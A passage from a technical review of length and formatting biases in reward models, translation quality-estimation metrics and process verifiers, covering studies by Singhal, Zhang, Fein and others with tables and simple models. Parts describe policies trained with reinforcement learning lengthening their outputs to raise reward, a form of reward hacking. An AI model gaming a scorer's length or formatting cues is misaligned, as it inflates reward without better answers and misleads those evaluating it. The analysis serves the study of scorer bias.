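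| Factuality | Markdown headers |
| Precise IF | None of 95 candidates |

The Focus subset of RewardBench 2 is the clearest case of labels that favour brevity, because its rejected answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. RewardBench 2 is a test set rather than training data, so the problem is that these cues can inflate the score of a reward model that already relies on them.

An association between a pattern and the labels does not show that a scorer uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on RewardBench 2, but they tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on a different task. The models had to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers had a language model rewrite examples to remove one pattern while keeping the correct answer the same, then measured how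 much the predictions changed. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither used the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01. Both used length, leaning towards "neutral" when the second sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the first. Removing that pattern lowered the probability of "neutral" by about 11 percentage points.

Labels in chat data, by contrast, often favour long outputs unless developers curate the data against verbosity. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined four sets of preference data and found that the preferred answers were longer on average in all four. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Ratings of translations follow a different pattern, because long translations without errors are scarce.

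Small differences in the training data can accompany strong preferences in the trained scorer. In the largest of the four sets, with 700,000 pairs, 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones contained bold text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave a reward model trained on this set 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had bold text. The model preferred the bold version 95.5% of the time. Emojis were slightly rarer in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones (0.49% compared with 0.61%), and in the same kind of test the model preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time. A scorer's preferences do not always match its training data, however. One derived from the Zephyr chat model favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they were slightly rarer in the preferred answers it was trained on.

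### Why training picks up the easy feature

Researchers found this problem in other tasks before they found it in reward models. As Ravuru and Srivastava recount, work from 2018 onwards found that models for comparing sentences relied on cues such as negation words and shared vocabulary, and similar cues turned up in fact checking and in questions about images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped such cases under the name "shortcut learning". Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that systematic bias in the annotation process makes the false cues more pronounced as the data set grows.

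A logistic model with two features shows how this happens. Let half the outputs be correct. The length feature $L$ is +1 for a short output and −1 for a long one. It matches the label (+1 for correct, −1 for incorrect) 80% of the time. Actual correctness depends on content, but the model reads content imperfectly, so its content feature $K$ matches the label only 70% of the time. Assume that the two features make their errors independently. The score is

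$$r = \sigma(w_L L + w_K K),$$

and both weights start at zero, so every output scores 0.5.

With cross-entropy loss, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average of $(c - r)$ times the feature, where the label $c$ is again 1 or 0. At the start, this average is 0.3 for length and 0.2 for content, so the weight on length grows 1.5 times as fast. As it grows, the remaining errors shrink, and so does the average for content. If the weight on length reached its best value before the weight on content changed at all, the average for content would fall from 0.2 to 0.13, or to 0.04 if length matched 95% of the labels instead of 80%.

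Training ends when neither weight has any pull left on it. That happens at $w_L = \log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and $w_K = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, which gives these scores:

| | Content looks sound | Content looks flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Short output | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Long output | 0.37 | 0.10 |

When the two features disagree, length outweighs apparent soundness. A long output that looks sound gets 0.37, while a short one that looks flawed gets 0.63. These scores are the true probabilities in the training data, given the features available to the model, so no other weights would give a lower loss.

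If the model read content more accurately, $w_K$ would rise while $w_L$ stayed at 1.39, so length would matter less, as with the content check described earlier. Whether a real network reaches that accuracy depends on how hard the content is to learn. Length is only a count, but judging whether one step of a proof follows from the last takes some mathematical ability, which the network has to develop or improve using a training signal that length has already weakened.

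If the two answers in a preference pair differ only in format, a reward model can reduce the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair only by scoring the preferred format higher. To test the effect of such pairs, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first deleted every example with a list from a preference data set and trained a reward model on the rest. In pairs that were identical except for a list, the list version won 51% of the time. They then added training pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the list version won 71.5% of the time, and at 0.70% it won 77.5%. Bold text needed more added pairs for a large effect. Its win rate rose from 57.5% with no added pairs to 61% at 0.14% and 88% at 0.70%. The data set had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs at most.

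The experiment was set up to make the bias easy to learn. The deletions had removed any pairs in which an answer with a list lost, and every added pair favoured the answer with a list. Ordinary data would contain counterexamples, so the same share of naturally biased pairs would probably have a smaller effect. A developer can remove lists from the data by deleting every example that contains one, but cannot do this with length because every output has a length.

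## Translation scorers that mark down longer translations

Machine translation provides the most complete evidence so far of a brevity bias traced from a scorer's training data to its scores. The scorers are quality-estimation (QE) metrics, which need no human reference, so developers can use them to choose among candidate translations or to filter translated text for training. In *Penalizing Length*, published in October 2025 and later revised, Zhang, Xu and colleagues defined length bias as the average score minus the true quality. They tested Google's MetricX-24 QE, a predecessor of MetricX-25; CometKiwi, a metric from the translation company Unbabel and its academic partners; and language models prompted to act as judges. The tests covered ten languages, each paired with English.

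### Error totals grow with the text

Much of the human rating data behind these metrics follows MQM, the scheme in which professional translators mark each error. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, worked out the weights that are now common. Their raters read each document in full and marked the errors in every segment, which is usually a sentence or a few sentences. The score of a segment is the sum of the weights of its errors, averaged over the raters:

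| Kind of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark (a matter of taste) | 0 |

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error after trying values from 1 to 10. It gave the best combination of a stable ranking of translation systems and the power to tell them apart.

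Total error penalties grow with the length of the text, so Freitag and colleagues told raters to mark no more than the five most severe errors in a segment, which limits its total to 25. This prevents very large penalties for long, bad segments, but it doesn't affect segments with only two or three errors, where the total still grows with length.

Perfect scores of zero also become rare as texts get longer, just as long derivations are less often error-free than short ones. Even good translators seldom achieve them. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, three sets of human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine system. For Chinese–English, the two human sets averaged about 3.5. The training data for a metric that learns from such ratings will contain many short texts with a perfect label and very few long ones.

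### Joining error-free segments

Zhang, Xu and colleagues first tested whether length lowers the score of an error-free translation. They joined error-free segments from one document in order, so that one passage contained only the first segment, the next contained the first two, and so on up to five. Joining the segments adds no errors, so the score should stay the same.

Every scorer marked the longer passages down. Between one segment and five, scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX and by 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi. For two judges built on Google's Gemini models the fall was 1.7 to 8.5 points. (The scorers use different scales of their own, so the sizes are easier to compare within a scorer than between them.)

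A related analysis compared MetricX's score for the first segment of a document with its score for the first five together. The score was lower for the five segments in 80.1% of 472 documents, ranging from 68.8% for Arabic to 90.7% for Japanese. This share is weaker evidence of length bias than the fall in the average score. If most segments score well and a few score badly, a passage of five will often contain a bad one. A metric that simply averaged its segment scores would then score more than half of the passages below their first segments, but it wouldn't lower the average score.

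Zhang, Xu and colleagues used error-free segments to answer the objection that an MQM total should get worse with length anyway. This works only if the segments really have no errors, and Freitag and colleagues' ratings of human translators suggest that this standard is hard to meet. If each segment had one overlooked penalty point, joining five segments would raise the correct total from 1 to 5, and a correspondingly lower metric score would be correct.

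A metric can also have a respectable reason to mark down a long text that really is clean, namely that it can't be sure. Suppose that each segment in the training data carries $\mu$ error points on average, and that the metric gets a noisy reading $s$ of the errors in a text of $n$ segments. If the noise in each segment is independent, the best linear estimate of the true total is

$$\hat e = n\mu + \rho\,(s - n\mu),$$

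where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the reading. A clean text with a reading of zero then gets an estimate of $(1-\rho)\,n\mu$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, that is 0.4 points for one segment and 2.0 for five. The estimate is reasonable, since most texts of that length do contain errors and the metric may have missed them, but it is wrong about the clean texts, and five times as wrong about the long ones. This is the same situation as the length-only scorer that was calibrated at every length and still underrated correct long answers.

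The Gemini judges need a different explanation, because nobody trained them on MQM totals. They receive instructions and three worked examples, then list the errors they find, and a program adds up the penalties. False alarms could lower the scores of longer translations even without a length preference. A judge that wrongly flags a minor error in every second clean segment will deduct, on average, 0.5 points from a one-segment translation and 2.5 points from a five-segment one.

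Prompted judges also tend to do the opposite and mark longer inputs down less. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu gave language models the same translations in pieces of different sizes: single segments (103 tokens on average), whole documents (507) and groups of five documents (2,713). The models reported far fewer errors when they read a document whole than segment by segment. Two of the three models in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, also ranked translation systems less accurately as the input grew.

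Domhan and Zhu suspect that the usual length of chatbot replies causes the effect. In a sample of ordinary chat data, 99% of replies were under 516 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of errors for a whole document averaged around 300 tokens, while its lists for the separate segments totaled about 1,000. Showing the models the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time largely removed the effect.

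The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose a judge finds two errors in the first segment of a document, ten when it reads all five segments separately, and five when it reads them together. The joined text scores worse than its first segment, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues found, but the judge flags only half as many errors as it did in the separate segments. Longer texts therefore get a larger total penalty but fewer flagged errors per sentence.

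### Two translations of the same text

In the joining experiment, the longer translation also covers more source text. Someone choosing among candidates instead compares shorter and longer translations of the same passage. To test this case, Zhang, Xu and colleagues assembled pairs of translations that differ in length but are equal in quality, and counted how often each scorer rated the shorter one higher. A scorer with no length bias should do so half the time.

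The result depends on whether the two translations in each pair are equally good. Automatic checks left 1,851 pairs. Two professional bilingual annotators per language then compared the translations with the source for accuracy and fluency, without seeing labels for which version was meant to be shorter. A pair stayed in only if both annotators independently judged the two versions equal overall. They rejected 92 pairs (5%), leaving 1,759.

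The low rejection rate might mean that the automatic checks worked well, or that the annotators were lenient about what counts as equal. Small real differences could remain and affect which version a metric scores higher, but they would produce a brevity bias only if they favoured the shorter version on average.

Over all 1,759 pairs, counting each tie as half a win, the shorter translation won 54.2% of the time with MetricX, 55.3% with CometKiwi and 53.2% with xCOMET-XL, a third learned metric. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points, so all three figures are distinguishable from 50%. The differences from 50% are small, though: a scorer that rates the shorter translation higher 54% of the time does so about one more time in every 25 pairs than a scorer with no length bias.

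Averaged over the ten languages, the shorter translation won between 50.4% and 60.4% of the time, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. CometKiwi showed practically no preference when the translations were out of English and a clear one when they were into English. Adding up the results for the separate languages shows how the preference changes with the difference in length:

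| Extra tokens in the longer version | Pairs out of English | MetricX | CometKiwi | Pairs into English | MetricX | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 482 | 54% | 50% | 569 | 51% | 53% |
| 20–40 | 191 | 59% | 47% | 220 | 54% | 69% |
| 40–60 | 106 | 62% | 58% | 87 | 47% | 71% |
| Over 60 | 54 | 59% | 44% | 28 | 64% | 86% |

The percentages show the share of pairs in which the shorter version won. They leave out a few pairs because the paper does not print results for very small groups. If length drives the preference, the share should rise as the difference in length grows. CometKiwi's share does rise for translations into English, from 53% to 86%, but for translations out of English it rises and falls without a pattern. MetricX favours the shorter version in seven of its eight cells, but the trend is uneven and the bottom rows contain few pairs.

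The results for single languages are too uncertain to support strong conclusions, because with about 90 pairs per language and direction, the margin of error is roughly 10 points. MetricX favored the longer translation in at least five of the twenty combinations, most strongly from Chinese into English, where the shorter one scored higher in 44% of pairs. All of these reversals are within the margin of error, as are all but about three of the results favoring shorter translations. The exceptions include English to Arabic, at 64%. CometKiwi has a few clearer cases, most clearly Japanese into English, where it scored the shorter translation higher in 76% of 70 pairs.

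Results for single languages also need caution because some changed sharply between the paper's two versions. In the October 2025 version, MetricX preferred the shorter translation in 75.9% of 116 pairs from Hindi into English. In the revision, that share is about 49% of 108 pairs. Removing eight pairs could not have brought it below 74%, so the revision must use largely different pairs. CometKiwi's preference for shorter translations from French into English also fell, from 74% to 54%. The averages changed less, though all four moved closer to 50%. MetricX's fell from about 57% to 56% out of English and from 55% to 52% into English, while CometKiwi's fell from 58% to about 50% and from 64% to about 60%, respectively. Overall, the learned metrics still favour the shorter version.

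Some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content, and a metric might have learned the normal length for each. Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked whether the preference for shorter translations was stronger or weaker in languages where human translations are long relative to the source. The correlation was positive for some scorers and negative for others, and only one, for CometKiwi on translations into English, was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Each test covered only ten languages, so it could reliably detect only a strong relationship.

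The prompted judges did not favor shorter translations as the learned metrics did. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B chose the shorter version 50.8% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 49.5%, but both often failed to answer in the required format, which left only 731 and 940 usable pairs and too few of the longest texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers for every pair and chose the shorter version 41.5% of the time. This is a verbosity bias, and it is further from 50% than the overall result for any of the three learned metrics. It also makes it less likely that the shorter versions were actually better, unless Gemini's preference for length was strong enough to hide the difference.

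Gemini-based judges therefore give a text a lower score when more sentences are added to it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to prefer the longer of two translations of the same text. The lower scores could come from false alarms adding up, since a text with five segments gives a judge more chances to flag an error that isn't there. Two translations of the same passage offer about the same number of chances, so a preference between them must have another cause. The joining experiment is thus a poor guide to how a judge will choose among candidate translations.

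### From the training labels to the penalty

Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined MetricX's training data to find out why it penalizes joined text. They found that perfect scores become rarer as translations get longer, which is expected when a score sums errors. A network trained on such data has few examples from which to learn that a long translation can be flawless. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main cause.

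Something else, such as the topics of longer texts, could produce the matching patterns in the labels and the scores. To test whether the labels cause the bias, the researchers changed them and retrained the metric. Error-density training uses error points per unit of length as the target instead of the total. A 20-token translation with one minor error and a 100-token translation with five have totals of 1 and 5, which makes the longer one look worse, but both have 0.05 points per token. If the rate of errors is the same in short and long texts, length no longer predicts the label.

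Training on these labels reduced the length effect. Scoring multiplies the prediction by the length to recover an ordinary total, so the improvement isn't just a change of units.

The conversion also helps to separate two explanations of the penalty. For any text $x$ of length $n$, the expected total error $e$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid x] = n\,\mathbb{E}[e/n \mid x],$$

because the length is fixed once the text is known. A perfect learner that minimised squared error would therefore arrive at the same score whether it trained on totals or on densities. In particular, the justified caution in the earlier formula, which expects more hidden errors in longer texts, would survive the change of labels. Since the penalty shrank, at least one of the two metrics must differ from the perfect learner. The most natural reading is that the original MetricX had learned to penalise length by more than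 the evidence in its training data warranted, although the retrained metric could also be penalising it too little.

Agreement with human ratings is one way to check which of the two went wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the original and the retrained metric on two standard measures, one for ranking translation systems and one for ranking individual translations. They used single sentences and joined texts of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens:

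| Test texts | Ranking systems: original | Ranking systems: density-trained | Ranking translations: original | Ranking translations: density-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 86.9 | 87.8 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| Up to 500 tokens | 87.2 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 86.6 | 86.6 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| Up to 2,000 tokens | 85.9 | 84.7 | 74.5 | 73.1 |

The retrained metric is as good as the original on sentences and at most 1.5 points worse on joined texts. Its largest losses are on the longest texts, where correcting for length should help most if the human ratings don't depend on length. The retraining may have overcorrected slightly, or a scorer that gives longer texts lower scores because they tend to contain more errors may still match the human ratings of joined texts better.

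The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause that Zhang, Xu and colleagues name, the shortage of long, error-free examples. Dividing by length leaves that shortage in place, since a text with one error has an error density above zero however long it is, but it removes the steady rise of the average label with length. In practice the shortage and the rise occur together, because both result from adding up errors. To tell their effects apart, one could keep the totals as labels and add many long, clean translations to the training data. If the penalty then disappeared, the shortage would be the better explanation.

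Giving the metric a human reference translation also weakened the effect but didn't remove it. MetricX-24 can score a translation using the source, a reference or both, and its scores fell less as the text got longer when it had a reference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. But a reference also makes errors easier to see, and in the formula above a more reliable reading (a higher $\rho$) reduces the penalty on clean text. The comparison doesn't show whether the length cue or the more reliable reading is responsible.

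There is good evidence that skewed labels contribute to MetricX's penalty on joined text. The evidence is weaker that they affect its preference between two translations of the same passage, where the effect of length was small. Skewed labels can't explain why the Gemini judges also marked down joined segments, so some of the fall in the learned metrics' scores may come from errors of judgement that add up with length, which better labels would not remove.

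### Scorers that needed only half the input

Researchers had already found QE metrics relying on convenient features of their data. In 2020, Sun, Guzmán and Specia, in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, trained scorers that saw only the source or only the translation. Such scorers should do badly, because judging whether a translation is faithful requires both.

The experiments used eight data sets from the 2018 and 2019 WMT competitions. The labels were HTER scores, which measure how much a professional translator had to edit a machine translation to make it acceptable, from 0 for no changes to 1 for a complete rewrite. The scorers were built on BERT, which Ravuru and Srivastava also tested for surface patterns. A scorer given only the translation reached 77% to 100% of the full model's correlation with the labels, and at least 90% on five of the eight data sets.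 Scorers given only the source sentence, which contains no information about what the translation system wrote, still reached 62% to 95%.

A scorer given only the source sentence can succeed because difficult sentences tend to get worse translations, much as hard maths problems tend to get wrong answers. A scorer given only the translation can detect whether it is fluent. Neither can check whether the translation preserves the meaning of the source. Sun and colleagues also found words and symbols that predicted the labels. The English–German data came from computer manuals full of repeated phrases such as "Click X to go to Y". In that data, 37% of translations contained a double quotation mark, and nearly three-quarters of those needed little or no editing.

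The labels were also skewed, because most translations were good. In the 2019 English–German test set, 15.8% of translations had an HTER above 0.3, but the BERT scorer predicted a value that high for only 2.3%. It rarely predicted high values, which were scarce in its training data. MetricX has a similar problem with long, clean translations, but in its case the scarce labels are perfect scores.

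Sun and colleagues tested whether the full models used the relation between the two texts by shuffling the source sentences so that they no longer matched the translations, and setting the correct HTER of the mismatched pairs to 1. The scorers' predictions had a correlation of between −0.04 and 0.05 with these labels, compared with 0.42 to 0.70 on the original tests. The partial-input results are firmer evidence, because a correlation can't be computed if every label is 1, and the paper does not explain why the labels varied.

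Sun and colleagues didn't examine length, and their labels didn't grow with the text as MQM totals do, because HTER is a rate. They responded by building a new data set of 60,000 translations from Wikipedia in six language pairs, with more varied topics and direct human ratings from 0 to 100. These ratings don't sum errors, but the data set consists of separate sentences, so a metric trained on it can still learn little about what makes a long translation good.

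## Reward models that moved from preferring long answers to preferring short ones

Early reward models for chatbots had the opposite bias to MetricX and preferred long answers, because their preference data tended to favour the longer answer. Some newer reward models give long answers lower scores, at least in mathematics. The most likely reason is a change in the training data, but the evidence for this is less direct than in translation.

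### When longer answers earned higher rewards

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from output length. They trained a reward model on each of three sets of preference pairs, then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels come from upvotes on technical questions and answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair and was prompted to make one worse, for example by a request for unhelpful output.

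| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average output before and after training (tokens) | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

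To get the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups. The within-group figure is based on little data, because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. In a second run, which held the model closer to its starting point, the within-group share of the gain was 15%. The share is higher on Stack partly because the starting model's outputs were already close to the length limit, so writing more could add little reward.

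For the last row they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when an output has exactly the target length $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Models trained on this formula won about as many comparisons as models trained on the learned reward.

The judges in these comparisons were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have preferred long answers too, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight outputs from the starting model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length won 56% with 118 tokens. They suggest that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the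 target length by being more descriptive.

The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers only modestly, yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and length averaged 0.72 among eight outputs for the same prompt. A high correlation doesn't require a strong preference in the data. A Bradley-Terry model given only which answer in each pair was longer would learn to score that answer just 0.23 points higher, but its scores would track length very well because nothing else would affect them. The real reward model had not learned much else, since it picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of the evaluation pairs.

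Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs of answers through training. The reward model gave both answers in most pairs similar scores. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer tended to score higher, and in most of the model's confident mistakes, the annotators had chosen the shorter answer.

Other work found the same preference. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that reward correlated strongly with length across 4,000 outputs for a reward model trained on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) tested 33 public reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and found that subtracting a simple length penalty noticeably improved their accuracy. This is indirect evidence of a bias toward long answers, because the penalty would also help if the benchmark's rejected answers happened to be longer.

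### One correct answer at two lengths

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. The oldest is from OpenAssistant and is built on the language model DeBERTa. Of the four newer models, three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). One of the Skywork models ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, try each GSM8K question 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct answer to be at least two to three times as long, adding explanation and context but keeping the final result. These rewrites averaged 477 words. Each reward model scored all three versions, and Fein and colleagues counted how often the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one:

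| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

Fein and colleagues report a statistically significant length effect in all five models. (They plot 95% intervals but do not print the values.)

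When answers were of ordinary length, the DeBERTa model chose the correct one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose, so a test in which every correct answer was verbose would have ranked it first among the five models.

The newer models have the opposite bias. They still usually rank the verbose correct answer above the incorrect one, but less reliably than they do the concise correct answer. The AllenAI model is close to chance when the correct answer is verbose. For at least a quarter of the questions, it ranked the incorrect answer below the concise correct answer but above the verbose one.

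### Whether the models penalise length or padding

The verbose answers may be worse, in which case the newer models are right to give them lower scores. The test allows for a small penalty for padding, and how small it has to be depends on how far the correct answers lead before the rewriting. As a rough estimate, assume that the difference in score between the correct and the incorrect answer is normally distributed over the questions, and that the rewriting lowers every difference by the same amount. The percentages in the table then imply that verbosity removes about a third of the correct answers' average lead for Skywork-Llama-8B, a little under half for the two Qwen-based models, and just over four-fifths for the AllenAI model. Defending the AllenAI model's scores therefore means arguing that padding a solution cancels most of the value of getting it right. That is hard to accept for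 a maths problem, where most users care most about getting the right answer.

Rewriting may also have introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues describe checking the answers before the rewriting, and an 8-billion-parameter model can make mistakes when it adds detail. But mistakes alone could account for the AllenAI model's result only if at least a quarter of the rewrites were wrong, which seems too many given that the rewriting model had a correct solution to work from. Skywork-Llama-8B's smaller fall would require only 7.5% of the rewrites to be wrong, so mistakes could explain much of it.

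The newer models behave differently with answers that nobody has padded. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length on three sets of ordinary outputs, before any correction:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all answers pooled | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K, within each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
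| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The first column uses rank correlations and the other two use linear ones. On RewardBench 2, all five models gave longer answers higher rewards. On AlpacaEval, where each model compared 64 responses to the same instruction, only the AllenAI model tended to give higher rewards to shorter ones. These correlations show that the newer models don't simply score shorter answers higher, but they don't rule out a brevity bias because they don't hold quality constant.

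The GSM8K column is the closest comparison to the padded answers, because both use questions from the same collection. In that column, the four newer models show almost no relation between reward and length, even though all four penalised the padded answers. Ordinary answers to the same question differ in length for many reasons, such as extra steps, a second method or a mistake, while the padded answers are longer because the rewriter was asked for more words. The newer models may therefore be reacting to redundant explanation rather than length itself, or the ordinary answers may vary too little in length for the penalty to show.

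Fein and colleagues describe what they measure as a preference for "information density above correctness", which fits either possibility. A scorer that penalizes redundancy still has a brevity bias if it ranks a correct answer below an incorrect one because the correct answer is more redundant. But correcting for word count would be the wrong fix, as it would be for the hedging scorer described earlier.

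### Whether curation caused the change

Fein and colleagues attribute the new bias to the training data. They write that the developers curated the newer models' data to eliminate a preference for verbose responses, and that these efforts can introduce a bias in the opposite direction. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The DeBERTa model differs from the others in architecture and general ability as well as in its data. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but are built on different language models. All three penalised the rewrites, as one would expect if the data determined the direction of the bias, but the fall ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points, so the underlying model matters too.

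In their own accounts, the developers emphasize accurate labels more than length. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators checked a first batch under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that the annotators had judged. The researchers repeated this for eight rounds, each time looking for new pairs that resembled the current reward model's mistakes. In a second stage, language models and reward models filtered tens of millions more pairs without human help.

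For each pair in the first stage, Liu, Zeng and colleagues recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging the pair. They did not record length separately, although concision could be one of the wanted qualities. They list resistance to stylistic biases among the strengths of the finished models. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests for such biases, their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82.6, compared with 64.7 for a model of the same size from their previous series. That score covers more than length, and a model can improve overall while acquiring a new preference that the benchmark doesn't detect.

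The AllenAI model comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. They trained a set of reward models to find out which training choices improve results on their benchmark. They stress two lessons, neither of which concerns length. The choice of starting model matters, and more than one pass through the training data can help.

Better labels could also unintentionally create a brevity bias. Wrong answers from language models tend to be longer, and were slightly longer even in the GSM8K triplets. If annotators get better at spotting wrong answers, they will reject more of the long ones. A developer could then measure less verbosity bias, count this as a success, and not notice that the scorer had begun to favor short answers. To test whether better labels or a deliberate effort against verbosity explains the change, one could train the same starting model on the pairs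 from before and after each stage of curation, then have every version score the concise and verbose answers.

Singhal and colleagues ran a simpler version of that experiment in 2023. They kept the starting model and the training method the same and changed only the preference pairs. If more pairs favoured the answer that was 20 tokens longer than favoured the one that was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped some of the former until the numbers matched, and they did the same for every other difference in length. They then retrained the reward models:

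| Data set | Correlation of reward with length, original / balanced | Accuracy, original / balanced |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 / −0.13 | 61.5% / 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 / −0.09 | 70% / 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 / 0.62 | 80% / 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing the preference data replaced the reward models' preference for long answers with a slight preference for short ones. The WebGPT result is weak evidence, because a reward model with an accuracy of 52.6% has learned almost nothing. The Stack model still did clearly better than guessing. When Singhal and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 after training with the original reward model. Changing the preference data alone was therefore enough to make training shorten answers instead of lengthening them. The simulated annotators preferred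 the shorter answers to those from standard training 57% of the time.

This does not always happen. With RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, even though length no longer predicted which reply won. Singhal and colleagues take this to mean that the bias can be harder to remove than an imbalance in the data would suggest. One possible reason is that the better replies in RLCD were more detailed. Matching the pairs on length would not have removed that cue, so a model that learned to reward detail would still have favoured long replies.

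Training data can set the direction of a reward model's length preference, as Singhal and colleagues showed on Stack. It can also shape formatting preferences. In the experiment described earlier, a small number of added pairs taught a reward model to prefer lists. Curation may have set the direction of the length preference in the Skywork and AllenAI models, but this is an inference from how their developers describe the data.

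### Process verifiers that favour longer steps

Verifiers that score single steps can instead prefer longer ones on the same kind of problem. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, lengthened steps from solutions to maths problems, either by repeating a step's text or by having a DeepSeek model rewrite it in more words with the same meaning and validity. They report that a process verifier consistently scored the longer versions higher than the originals.

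They present this result as plots of score against length and give no average difference, so it is hard to compare with the effects that Fein and colleagues measured. The plots show the DeepSeek rewrites but not the repeated steps. A strong model that adds detail may make a step's reasoning easier to follow, and a verifier could fairly reward that. Repetition adds nothing, so a separate result for the repeated steps would be better evidence of a verbosity bias.

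Even with these reservations, the results show that expanding correct mathematics doesn't lower its score with every scorer. Both groups asked a language model to expand the mathematics without changing its content. The newer outcome reward models gave the expanded text lower scores, while the process verifiers gave it higher ones. The difference must come from how the scorers were trained or from what they score.

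Zheng and colleagues tested verifiers trained on two sets of step labels. PRM800K has 800,000 labels that human annotators gave to steps in solutions to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd has 400,000 labels that a program generated for MATH and GSM8K problems. Both sets mark individual steps as right or wrong, whereas the Skywork and AllenAI models learned from pairs of whole answers. A whole solution often gets longer when the writer is lost, but a single step can also be too short. Zheng and colleagues point out that one or two words can hardly express clear and correct reasoning, so very short steps are less likely to be correct. A verifier trained on such steps could learn to prefer longer ones. The paper offers this as an example of how length and correctness might be linked, not as an explanation of the bias.

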